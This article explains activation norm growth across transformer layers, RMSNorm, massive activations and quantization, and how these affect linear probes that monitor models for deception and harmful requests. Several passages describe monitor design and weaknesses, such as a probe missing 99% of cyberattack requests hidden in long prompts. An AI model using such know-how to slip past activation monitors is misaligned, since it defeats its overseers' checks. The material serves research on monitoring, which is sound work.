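# Activation norm growth across layers and its effects on monitoring probes

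## Residual streams, linear probes and quantization

Activation norm growth is the increase, from layer to layer, in the length of the vectors that a transformer language model computes as it processes text. For safety monitoring, developers train small classifiers, called probes, on these vectors to detect signs of deception, harmful requests or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A probe's output depends on the size of its inputs, so norm growth can shift the output and makes probes at different layers harder to compare. Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, also changes these inputs.

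### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has two sublayers: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which processes each token's vector separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each sublayer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The running total for a token is called its residual stream, and the numbers in it are called activations.

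Most modern models are pre-norm transformers, in which each sublayer updates the stream like this:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(Norm(x(l)))

The vector x(l) is one token's residual stream just before sublayer l, and x(l+1) is the stream just after it. The function f is the sublayer's calculation. (Attention also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) Norm rescales only the copy of the vector that enters the sublayer, while the x(l) to the left of the plus sign goes forward unchanged. A pre-norm model therefore never rescales the stream itself, whereas early transformers normalized it at the output of each block. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus every sublayer output so far, so it tends to get longer as outputs are added, unless they cancel.

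### Norm, RMS and normalization

The length of a vector is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The root mean square, or RMS, is the typical size of one coordinate:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d) = ‖x‖ / √d

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ is the norm. Within one model d is fixed, so the two measures rise and fall together.

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use. RMSNorm divides each coordinate of a vector by the vector's root mean square, then multiplies it by a learned gain for that coordinate. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation.

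Take the three-coordinate vector (1, 2, 2), and set all gains to 1. Its norm is 3, its RMS is about 1.73, and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.58, 1.15, 1.15). Now make the vector ten times longer: (10, 20, 20). The norm is 30 and the RMS is 17.3, but division by the RMS gives (0.58, 1.15, 1.15) again. Zhang and Sennrich prove the general case, which follows from the fact that multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its RMS by the same number. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the match is very close and not exact.)

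The next sublayer therefore receives the same input in both cases and produces the same output. Suppose that output is (1, −1, 0). Adding it changes the short stream to (2, 1, 2) and the long one to (11, 19, 20). Their norms are 3 and 29.7, so the streams still differ in length. The output turns the short stream by about 27 degrees and the long one by less than 3, so a sublayer has to produce a larger output to turn a longer stream by the same angle.

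*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes residual magnitude as having little consequence in the forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output. Magnitude matters more during training, because the gradient, which the training procedure uses to calculate each weight change, shrinks in proportion to 1/RMS as it passes back through a normalization step.

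### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A higher score s means stronger evidence for whatever the probe detects. Many designs pass the score through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to detect harmful exchanges. Linear probes are tiny compared with the models they monitor. The single-layer probe in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has 3,584 weights on a model with 7 billion parameters.

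To train a probe, a researcher collects examples of both classes, such as harmful and harmless requests, runs the language model on them and records the vectors at a chosen layer. Logistic regression then adjusts w and b to minimize cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Researchers commonly add a second penalty on the squared norm of w to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

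The direction of a difference-of-means probe is the mean vector of one class minus that of the other, so it needs no such search. If the mean vector is (3, 2, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2, 2) for harmless ones, then w = (2, 0, 0), and the two means project to 6 and 2. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the decision boundary at the midpoint of the projected means. The midpoint here is 4, so b = −4. A new vector (2.5, 7, 1) scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

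*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls this method mass-mean probing and gives a reason to prefer it. When a second feature overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts w away from the feature's direction to reduce the interference. In tests on true and false statements, the difference-of-means probe was less accurate than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and about equally accurate on the two larger ones. However, adding or subtracting its direction in the activations changed the model's answers more than doing the same with the logistic regression direction in seven of eight conditions. This advantage may not be general. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that logistic regression was better for detection and difference-of-means was better for steering on deception and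 high-stakes situations. For sycophancy, agreement with a user against the facts, difference-of-means was better for detection and logistic regression was better for steering.

This kind of score applies to a single token, so a monitor needs a way to produce one score for a whole conversation. Designers use the last token's score, the average, the maximum or a learned combination, and this choice can determine whether the monitor works at all. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its scores over all tokens. The probe missed 99% of the cyberattack requests they had buried in very long prompts.

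Designers also choose whether to keep the vector's length in the probe's input. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, take the residual stream "before the layer norm", which keeps its length. Wu and Wei standardize the activations for their single-layer probe with statistics from the training examples. For a second probe that reads all layers at once, they divide each layer's vector by its own RMS before joining the vectors.

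### Why monitors read activations

The main reason to monitor with probes is that they add little computation. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second language model as capable as the first could double the computing bill. The monitored model has already computed its activations to produce its answer, so a probe adds only a weighted sum. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models of similar accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

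Companies now rely on probes in production. Google DeepMind has deployed them against cyber misuse in Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the company's earlier classifiers. Anthropic also found that probes and text classifiers catch partly different cases. Another reason to use probes for detecting deception is that a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer.

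### Thresholds, AUROC and false positives

To turn scores into decisions, a monitor's operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every example that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a probe's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful examples score 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 1, the harmful example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.75 if every score becomes ten times larger.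 But a threshold of 3.5, which used to flag two of the four examples, now flags all of them.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds operators can use in practice. At a 1% false-positive rate, a service with a million harmless messages a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless examples exceed it, then measure the share of harmful examples that do. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tested. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for probes transferred between language models. At a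 10% false-positive rate, recall on BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe exchanges, fell from 82% for a probe trained on the same model to 55% for an uncalibrated transferred one, a wider gap than in AUROC.

### Quantization

Quantization stores or computes numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026) gives a common rule: divide the original number by a scale s, round to the nearest integer and add an offset, which is often zero for weights. Here s is a step size, unrelated to a probe's score. With a step of 0.1 and no offset, 0.234 becomes the integer 2, which stands for 0.2. Four bits allow 16 values, and storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need to about a quarter.

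Weights are fixed after training, so an operator can round them once, before deployment, but activations change with every input, so the software can only round them while the model runs. Weight-only quantization, as *OneComp* (2026) describes it, keeps the weight matrices in low precision and the activations in floating point. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) calls the 3-bit and 4-bit versions a standard deployment technique. A probe on such a model still receives floating-point activations, but they are computed with slightly altered weights.

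Rounding the activations as well is harder, because when values share a step size, it must be large enough to accommodate the largest of them. *CodeGEMM* (2025) cites extreme activations more than 2,000 times the typical value. A step size large enough for those would round most ordinary values to zero or close to it.

### Growth of the whole vector and extreme values

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "unbounded magnitude growth and activation outliers" as two problems with the residual stream in large models. The two are easy to confuse because both make activations large.

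*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth of activation norms from layer to layer as systemic in pre-norm models, and disputes the common view that it is a defect. In the simplest case, every coordinate increases by about the same factor, as from (1, 2, 2) to (10, 20, 20). Normalization cancels a uniform increase before the next sublayer.

RMSNorm does not cancel an extreme value in one coordinate, and that value shrinks the other coordinates in the normalized vector. If (1, 2, 2) becomes (100, 2, 2), the RMS rises from 1.73 to 57.8, and the vector after RMSNorm is about (1.73, 0.03, 0.03). The second and third coordinates are still 2 in the residual stream, but the next sublayer receives them at about a thirtieth of their former size. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm in video generation models.

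Extreme values take two forms in language models. An outlier feature is a fixed coordinate that is much larger than the others across many tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token of the text, and its size hardly varies with the input. Neither shows up reliably in an average. McClendon and colleagues warn against treating a token's RMS, its largest coordinate and the ratio of that coordinate to the median as interchangeable. During training, they saw the ratio rise while the largest coordinate shrank, because the median shrank faster. The norm alone doesn't reliably reveal extreme values either. The vectors (100, 2, 2) and (33, 67, 67) both have a norm of about 100, but the first points almost entirely along one axis, while the second is roughly (1, 2, 2) scaled up by 33.

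## How activation norms grow from layer to layer

A 2023 study measured norm growth mainly in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers ran dozens of short texts through the model, most of them written by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training data, and recorded the norm of each token's residual stream at every layer. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of about 4.9 over those 36 layers (1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9).

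The same researchers compared several GPT-2 models with Meta's OPT family and with GPT-Neo and Pythia, both from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. In most of the models, norms grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. Norms grew faster in the smallest GPT-2 models, and the growth rate rose with depth. In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the typical coordinate grew from about 2 to nearly 16, an average of roughly 21% per layer. In some of the EleutherAI models, norms fell in the later layers. The averages exclude the first token of each text, which follows a very different curve.

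### How an update changes the length of the stream

When a sublayer adds its output f to the stream x, the squared norm of the result is

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·f + ‖f‖²

The middle term depends on the angle between the two vectors. It is positive if f points partly along x, zero if the two are orthogonal (at right angles), and negative if f points partly against x. Let r be the update's norm as a fraction of the stream's, ‖f‖/‖x‖, and let c be the cosine of the angle. Dividing by ‖x‖² and taking the square root gives the growth factor:

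‖x + f‖ / ‖x‖ = √(1 + 2rc + r²)

For growth of 4.5%, the expression under the root has to equal 1.045², or about 1.092. If the update is perfectly aligned with the stream, c is 1 and r is 0.045. If it is orthogonal, the middle term vanishes, r² has to supply the whole 0.092, and r is about 0.30. The same 4.5% can therefore come from updates of very different sizes, and they turn the stream by very different angles:

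| Cosine between update and stream | Update needed, as a share of the stream's norm | Angle by which the stream turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 4.5% | 0° |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 4° |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 30% | 17° |
| −0.1 | 42% | 24° |

Norms alone are thus weak evidence of how much each layer changes the direction of the stream, which is nearly all that the next sublayer receives. In GPT2-XL, the researchers measured much more growth than orthogonal updates of the observed sizes would have produced, and much less than fully aligned ones would have, so the real updates are partly aligned.

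The formula also explains why the norm usually grows. The stream shrinks only if c is below −r/2, so a negative c is not always enough. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost orthogonal, and an orthogonal update always makes the stream longer.

### Exponential, linear and square-root growth

Norms grow exponentially if r and c stay the same from layer to layer, whatever the angle, because updates then get longer in proportion to the stream. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe exponential growth in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, but their derivation assumes that updates are aligned with the stream and then uses √(1 + r²), the formula for orthogonal updates.

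Updates of a fixed size give slower growth. If they are orthogonal to everything already in the stream, their squared norms simply add up:

‖x_n‖² = ‖x_0‖² + n‖f‖²

If each layer adds an update of the same length, orthogonal to the residual stream, the norm after many layers is roughly proportional to √n, where n is the number of updates. For example, if each update is 30% of the starting norm, the first increases the norm by 4.5% and the 36th by only about 1%. The stream is then 2.1 times its original length, compared with 4.9 times under exponential growth of 4.5% per update. If the fixed-size updates are instead perfectly aligned with the stream, the norm grows linearly, and 36 updates of 4.5% of the starting norm make the stream 2.6 times as long.

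Theoretical work on pre-norm transformers allows for growth rates from square-root to exponential. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) calculates that the variance of the coordinates, which equals the squared RMS when their mean is zero, rises linearly with the number of layers, so the norm grows as the square root of depth. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Song and colleagues prove only that variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, although the abstract describes the growth as exponential without qualification. Their proof assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which describes trained models poorly. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the norm can grow almost linearly early in training, when the layers' outputs point in about the same direction as the token's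 starting vector.

Experiments consistently show that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, but they don't support a single growth law. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models trained with the same width but different numbers of layers, deeper models had higher variance at the last layer. The RMS of activations also rises with layer depth in the open OLMo-2 models, which complicates tests that add noise to activations.

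### Why later layers write larger updates

The norm of the residual stream grew exponentially across layers in GPT2-XL. MLP outputs grew at about the same rate, as did attention outputs until around layer 30. This growth needs an explanation, because normalization gives every sublayer an input of standard size, so a larger stream cannot by itself produce larger outputs.

The 2023 researchers considered two explanations for this growth. Later layers might have larger weights and so produce larger outputs from inputs of the same size. Alternatively, the direction of the stream might carry some property that survives normalization and leads to larger outputs. One candidate is the number of features present. If later streams contain more features, more of a sublayer's neurons could respond, even though the input is no larger.

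For attention, the researchers looked at the matrices that convert a token's normalized vector into an attention head's output. The sizes of these matrices grew with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs, which favours larger weights as the explanation for the growth. But when the researchers multiplied random vectors by the matrices and summed over all 25 heads in a layer, the result was about five times larger than the model's real attention output. One possible reason is that heads often direct much of their attention to the first token, whose contribution may be small. Another is that random vectors don't represent real residual streams well.

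The MLPs were given random vectors with the same mean and variance at every layer, so any growth in the outputs had to come from the layers themselves. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew exponentially at the same rate as in normal operation, which again suggests that the cause is in the weights. The outputs were also much larger than in normal operation, because random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs.

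The researchers then measured the norms of the individual MLP weight matrices, and none rose at the rate needed to explain the growth. The share of active neurons did rise exponentially between about layers 5 and 20, and it also rose for random inputs. Much of the growth therefore appears to be built into the weights, although no single matrix's norm accounts for it. The tests don't rule out a contribution from information carried in the residual stream's direction, and they don't explain how the attention outputs reach their actual size.

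It was also unclear why training would produce such weights. Developers usually train with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks large weights, yet the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models all had long periods of growth. This may be partly because developers often exempt the learned gains in the normalization steps from weight decay. Training could then enlarge a sublayer's input, and with it the output, without increasing the penalty.

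### Overwriting instead of cancelling

The researchers' preferred explanation was that growth helps because a transformer can overwrite old information more easily than it can cancel it. To remove a vector v from the stream, a sublayer has to add exactly −v. But the sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream, so it has no direct information about v's original length.

Suppose two tokens' streams both contain a feature of size 10, but one stream has a norm of 50 and the other a norm of 100. Scaled to unit length, the feature has size 0.2 in the first stream and 0.1 in the second. To cancel the feature, a sublayer would have to multiply this scaled value by −50 in the first stream and −100 in the second. If its weights multiply by −75 for both, it adds −15 and −7.5, which leaves −5 in the first stream and 2.5 in the second. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*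 makes the general point that a layer can match the norm only on average, so it overshoots for tokens with unusually short streams and undershoots for those with unusually long ones.

Writing new information at a slightly larger size avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the length of anything already in the stream. Old content then matters less as new content accumulates. A model can still learn to cancel old content where the norm is predictable, and the researchers suggested that this might explain the falling norms in some EleutherAI models. The overwriting account is a hypothesis that they did not test directly.

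### What happens to early information

Suppose an early layer writes a feature of size 10 into a stream of norm 50, and no later layer alters the feature. Its size is 20% of the stream's norm. If the norm then grows 4.9 times, to 245, the feature still has size 10, but its share falls to about 4%. After normalization, a later sublayer receives the feature at about a fifth of its former size.

An experimenter modified GPT2-XL so that each sublayer received only the outputs of a limited window of preceding layers, then measured the loss, a penalty for poor text prediction. With a very short window the loss was close to 9, compared with 3.14 for the unmodified model. It fell most steeply as the window widened from about 10 layers to 25, and further widening brought smaller gains. This is the expected result if a layer's output has less influence on more distant layers. However, the test overstates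 the effect, because a 25-layer window does not restrict the first 25 of the model's 48 layers.

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes early information as buried in the accumulated sum. Later layers can still preserve it by writing the same feature again or amplifying it. Whether they do depends on the directions of their updates, which researchers have measured in newer models.

### Update sizes in Llama and Qwen models

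Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the norms of the residual stream and of every sublayer's output in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 80-layer model, on ten maths word problems. The norm of the stream rose rapidly, while those of the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Each layer's update was a fairly steady fraction of the stream in the first half of the network and a much smaller fraction from the middle onwards. This drop was sharpest in the attention sublayers. Updates were relatively large again in the last few layers. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had the same pattern.

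This differs from GPT2-XL, where updates grew along with the residual stream for most of the network. Csordás and colleagues suggest weight decay as an explanation. Before training, all sublayers produce outputs of about the same expected size, so later outputs are small relative to the stream, whose norm has grown by then. Training can compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this.

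They also measured the cosine between each layer's update and the residual stream. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then negative through most of the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle, at about the point where the relative size of the updates dropped. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and a value near zero as adding new ones. By this interpretation, Llama does a lot of erasing in its first half, which is evidence against a strong version of the overwriting hypothesis.

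The stream grows even while updates point against it, which the growth formula allows if the updates are large enough. For example, an update half as long as the stream, with a cosine of −0.1, lengthens it by about 7%. In the second half of the network, smaller updates can also lengthen the stream because they point partly along it.

The pattern was less consistent in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The effect of their later layers fell less than in Llama, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the early layers had less effect than the late ones. These results come from a few model families and a small set of maths problems, so the drop at the middle may not be a general property of language models.

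### Do small updates mean idle layers?

A small relative update could mean that a layer does little, as Sun and colleagues argue. They attribute this to pre-norm growth. As the stream's variance rises, the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input approaches the identity matrix, so the layer passes its input on almost unchanged. When they removed single layers from pre-norm models, including versions of Qwen3 and Llama 2, removing a deep layer hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes the stream after each addition, the deep layers mattered most.

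BERT differs from modern models in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalization. The contrast was the same. In the pre-norm model, the streams at neighbouring deep layers pointed in very similar directions, and removing most layers after the first made little difference. In the other model, the deeper layers had more distinct streams, and removing them made more difference.

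When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the model's predictions for later tokens barely changed. But its predicted probabilities for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. Late layers seem to refine the next-word prediction without producing intermediate results for other layers to use. A multiple-choice score can miss this refinement, because the probabilities can shift without changing which answer is ranked most likely.

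Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give a further reason for caution. They measured how similar the streams at different layers are, using sixteen models and 10,000 passages of text. For each pair of layers they computed centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that doesn't change if all the vectors at a layer get longer by the same factor. They averaged the score over all pairs separated by k layers, called that average ρ(k), and combined the averages into one number:

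D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over every separation k from 1 to L − 1. The effective depth D_eff would equal L if all layers were unrelated and 1 if all were identical.

Residual addition alone can produce a low effective depth, so a low value doesn't prove that most layers are redundant. Suppose every layer adds an update unrelated to all the others. The streams at layers 10 and 20 still share ten updates, so their CKA is 10/20, or 0.5. The average over all pairs of layers is also about 0.5, which gives an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1) for a model with L layers. This is below 2 for any number of layers, and is 1.94 for a 32-layer model.

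Fifteen of the sixteen models were below this reference value, by about 20% to 44%. Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, had an effective depth of roughly 1.5. Gahtan and colleagues then recalculated the reference with each model's real update sizes, and the gap remained, so unequal update sizes do not explain it. When they used the real similarities between updates instead, the reference fell below the measured values, which indicates that the gap comes mainly from updates that resemble one another. Gemma 3 12B was the one model above the reference, because of a few very long vectors. It also fell below the reference when they rescaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging.

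Models with random weights had effective depths in the same low range as trained ones, so most of the effect comes from the architecture. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that a low effective depth isn't evidence of unused layers, because an update can be useful even if the stream is very similar before and after it. Similarly, norm growth makes each update a smaller part of the stream, but an update's relative size doesn't measure what the layer computes.

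### Architectures that limit growth

Model designers have tried to limit norm growth mainly so that deep layers contribute more. *LayerRoPE* divides their methods into those that reduce what enters or leaves the residual stream and those that replace the single running sum.

The LayerNorm Scaling method of Sun and colleagues belongs with the first group. It multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so the sixteenth layer's input is a quarter of its usual size. In theory, this lowers the upper limit on variance growth from exponential to roughly quadratic. The method greatly reduced the measured growth in a 130-million-parameter model and improved training results for models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested whether it also makes models use their later layers more. The paper found no discernible benefit on three measures,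 and computation moved towards the earlier layers, so slower growth evidently does not guarantee better use of depth.

Another simple remedy is to start with a larger norm, so that the first updates are less dominant. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports raising the initial norm from about 2 to about 45. This flattened the norm curve in the early layers but worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4.

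Some models normalize each sublayer's output as well as its input. *Peri-LN* (2025) compares this arrangement with the older placements. Normalizing the outputs controls the size of each update, but their sum can still grow. If every output has an RMS of c and all are orthogonal, the sum of n outputs has an RMS of c√n. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore adds depth-dependent scaling to keep the stream's RMS near c. This scaling assumes orthogonal outputs, so the RMS would still rise if they tended to point the same way, as updates in the second half of Llama do with the stream.

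Normalizing the stream itself removes the growth, but it can weaken or destabilize gradients. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses ordinary pre-norm layers inside each block and normalizes the outer stream only at the end of the block, so the scale can still grow within a block.

*Attention Residuals* replaces the sum altogether. The input to each layer is a weighted average of the token's starting vector and all earlier outputs:

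h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_(l−1)v_(l−1)

Here v₀ is the starting vector and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights α are positive and add up to 1, so the weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however deep the model is. The model calculates the weights separately for each token. It uses normalized copies of the vectors, so a large output doesn't get a high weight just because it is large. An early output can receive a high weight at a late layer, so it doesn't necessarily fade with depth.

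Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory in large training runs. To reduce this, the Kimi Team's block version groups layers into about eight blocks, adds up outputs within each block as usual, and averages over the block totals. With this version, output sizes stayed bounded across depth in a model with 48 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger model that uses the block version, with four attention and four MLP-type sublayers in each block. Its developers kept a learned gain in the normalization step because it improved performance, although it can let differences in vector size affect the weights in the average again.

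The block version doesn't guarantee a flat profile. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) found that output sizes varied substantially from block to block in its own training runs. These models also have no single running total like the usual residual stream. A probe could use either the weighted average that enters a layer or the partial sum within a block, which starts again at every block boundary.

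## Very large activations in a few coordinates and tokens

The growth rates for GPT2-XL exclude the first token of each text because its norm rises much faster than other tokens' norms. In many language models, a single early layer makes the first token's vector hundreds of times longer, and nearly all of the added length is in a few coordinates. Ordinary tokens also have unusually large coordinates, but these are much smaller and seem to have different causes.

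### Outlier features and massive activations

The usual definition of an outlier feature comes from *LLM.int8()* (2022), a quantization paper by Tim Dettmers and colleagues. A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. In the large models tested, a coordinate was an outlier either in most layers or in none.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described and named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely defined these as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations per layer, and at most four were massive. All the massive ones were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop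 or line break. In Llama 2 70B, some values were above 15,000.

Over 100 texts, the largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of only 141. Setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear left the model unable to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, much like the constant b in a linear probe's score.

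The same researchers searched for outlier features in Llama 2 and found 10 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25 in the 13-billion one, none in a coordinate with massive activations. In GPT-2 Medium, however, one coordinate can have both an outlier feature and massive activations. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the same coordinates stood out at every token in that model, with the most extreme values at the first token. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports extreme values in Llama, Mistral, OPT, MPT and Falcon models, but they are more scattered in OPT-6.7B than in Llama 2 13B.

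### Change with depth

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last two of the model's 32 layers. In Llama 2 13B, they appear at layer 4. The first token's norm therefore jumps, levels off and falls, while an ordinary token's norm tends to grow gradually.

Two coordinates can account for nearly all of a vector's norm. Suppose the first token in Llama 2 7B has values of 2,560 and −1,510 in two coordinates and a magnitude of 1 in each of the other 4,094. Its norm is about 2,973, and the two large values alone would give 2,972. The RMS is about 46, so with all gains set to 1, RMSNorm turns the large values into roughly 55 and −33 and shrinks the others to a magnitude of about 0.02. The next sublayer therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the first word is.

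These values develop during training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed nine Pythia models through training and found no massive activations at the random starting weights. By the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion one and 3,200 times in the 12-billion one. The ratios were highest in the middle layers and much lower in the first few and last one or two. Small models can thus have the same pattern without reaching the 1,000-fold threshold.

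*DINOv3* (2025) reports that a few coordinates have very large values in a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, and these coordinates are large across all patches and images. Their values grow with depth and are largest at the output. Removing the coordinates from the trained model made no significant difference to performance, whereas removing massive activations from Llama 2 was catastrophic. Suppressing the DINOv3 coordinates with a penalty during training did hurt performance, so they may still matter for learning.

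The two models show that extreme coordinates can either level off or keep growing across layers. They differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish a general difference between vision and language models. A plot of the largest activation at each layer doesn't show whether a few tokens are extreme or one coordinate is large across all tokens.

### How one layer creates a massive activation

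Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning trace massive activations to particular sublayers. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the layer where these activations first appear the Massive Emergence Layer. It ranges from layer 2 to layer 7 across the ten models they list. In Qwen3-4B it was layer 7 for every kind of text they tried, at lengths from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) worked out what this layer computes, mainly in Llama 2 7B.

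The process begins with attention. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards a particular direction, s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text, 98.4% to 99.9% developed massive activations, depending on the model. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose starting vectors had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

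Before the MLP, RMSNorm then normalizes the vector and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. The result is longer when the vector's largest coordinates have large gains. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector was unusually concentrated in the coordinates with the largest gains, and that its normalized vector was much longer than those of other tokens.

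The MLP provides most of the amplification. In Llama models, it calculates

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the normalized vector, the W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For tokens about to develop massive activations, it has little effect, so the MLP in effect multiplies two linear functions of h. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that the output in an affected coordinate k is then approximately

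y_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)² = λ_k d cos²θ

The vector s has length 1, θ is the angle between s and h, d is the number of coordinates, and λ_k is a constant set by the weights. The gains of RMSNorm are folded into the weight matrices, so h always has a norm of √d. Because the cosine is squared, a token with a cosine of 0.8 gets an output 64 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.1. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s but differ in λ_k, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

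Residual addition carries the values forward through later layers, whose updates to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few sublayers cancel the values by adding others of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 creates the massive activations and the MLP of layer 31 cancels them.

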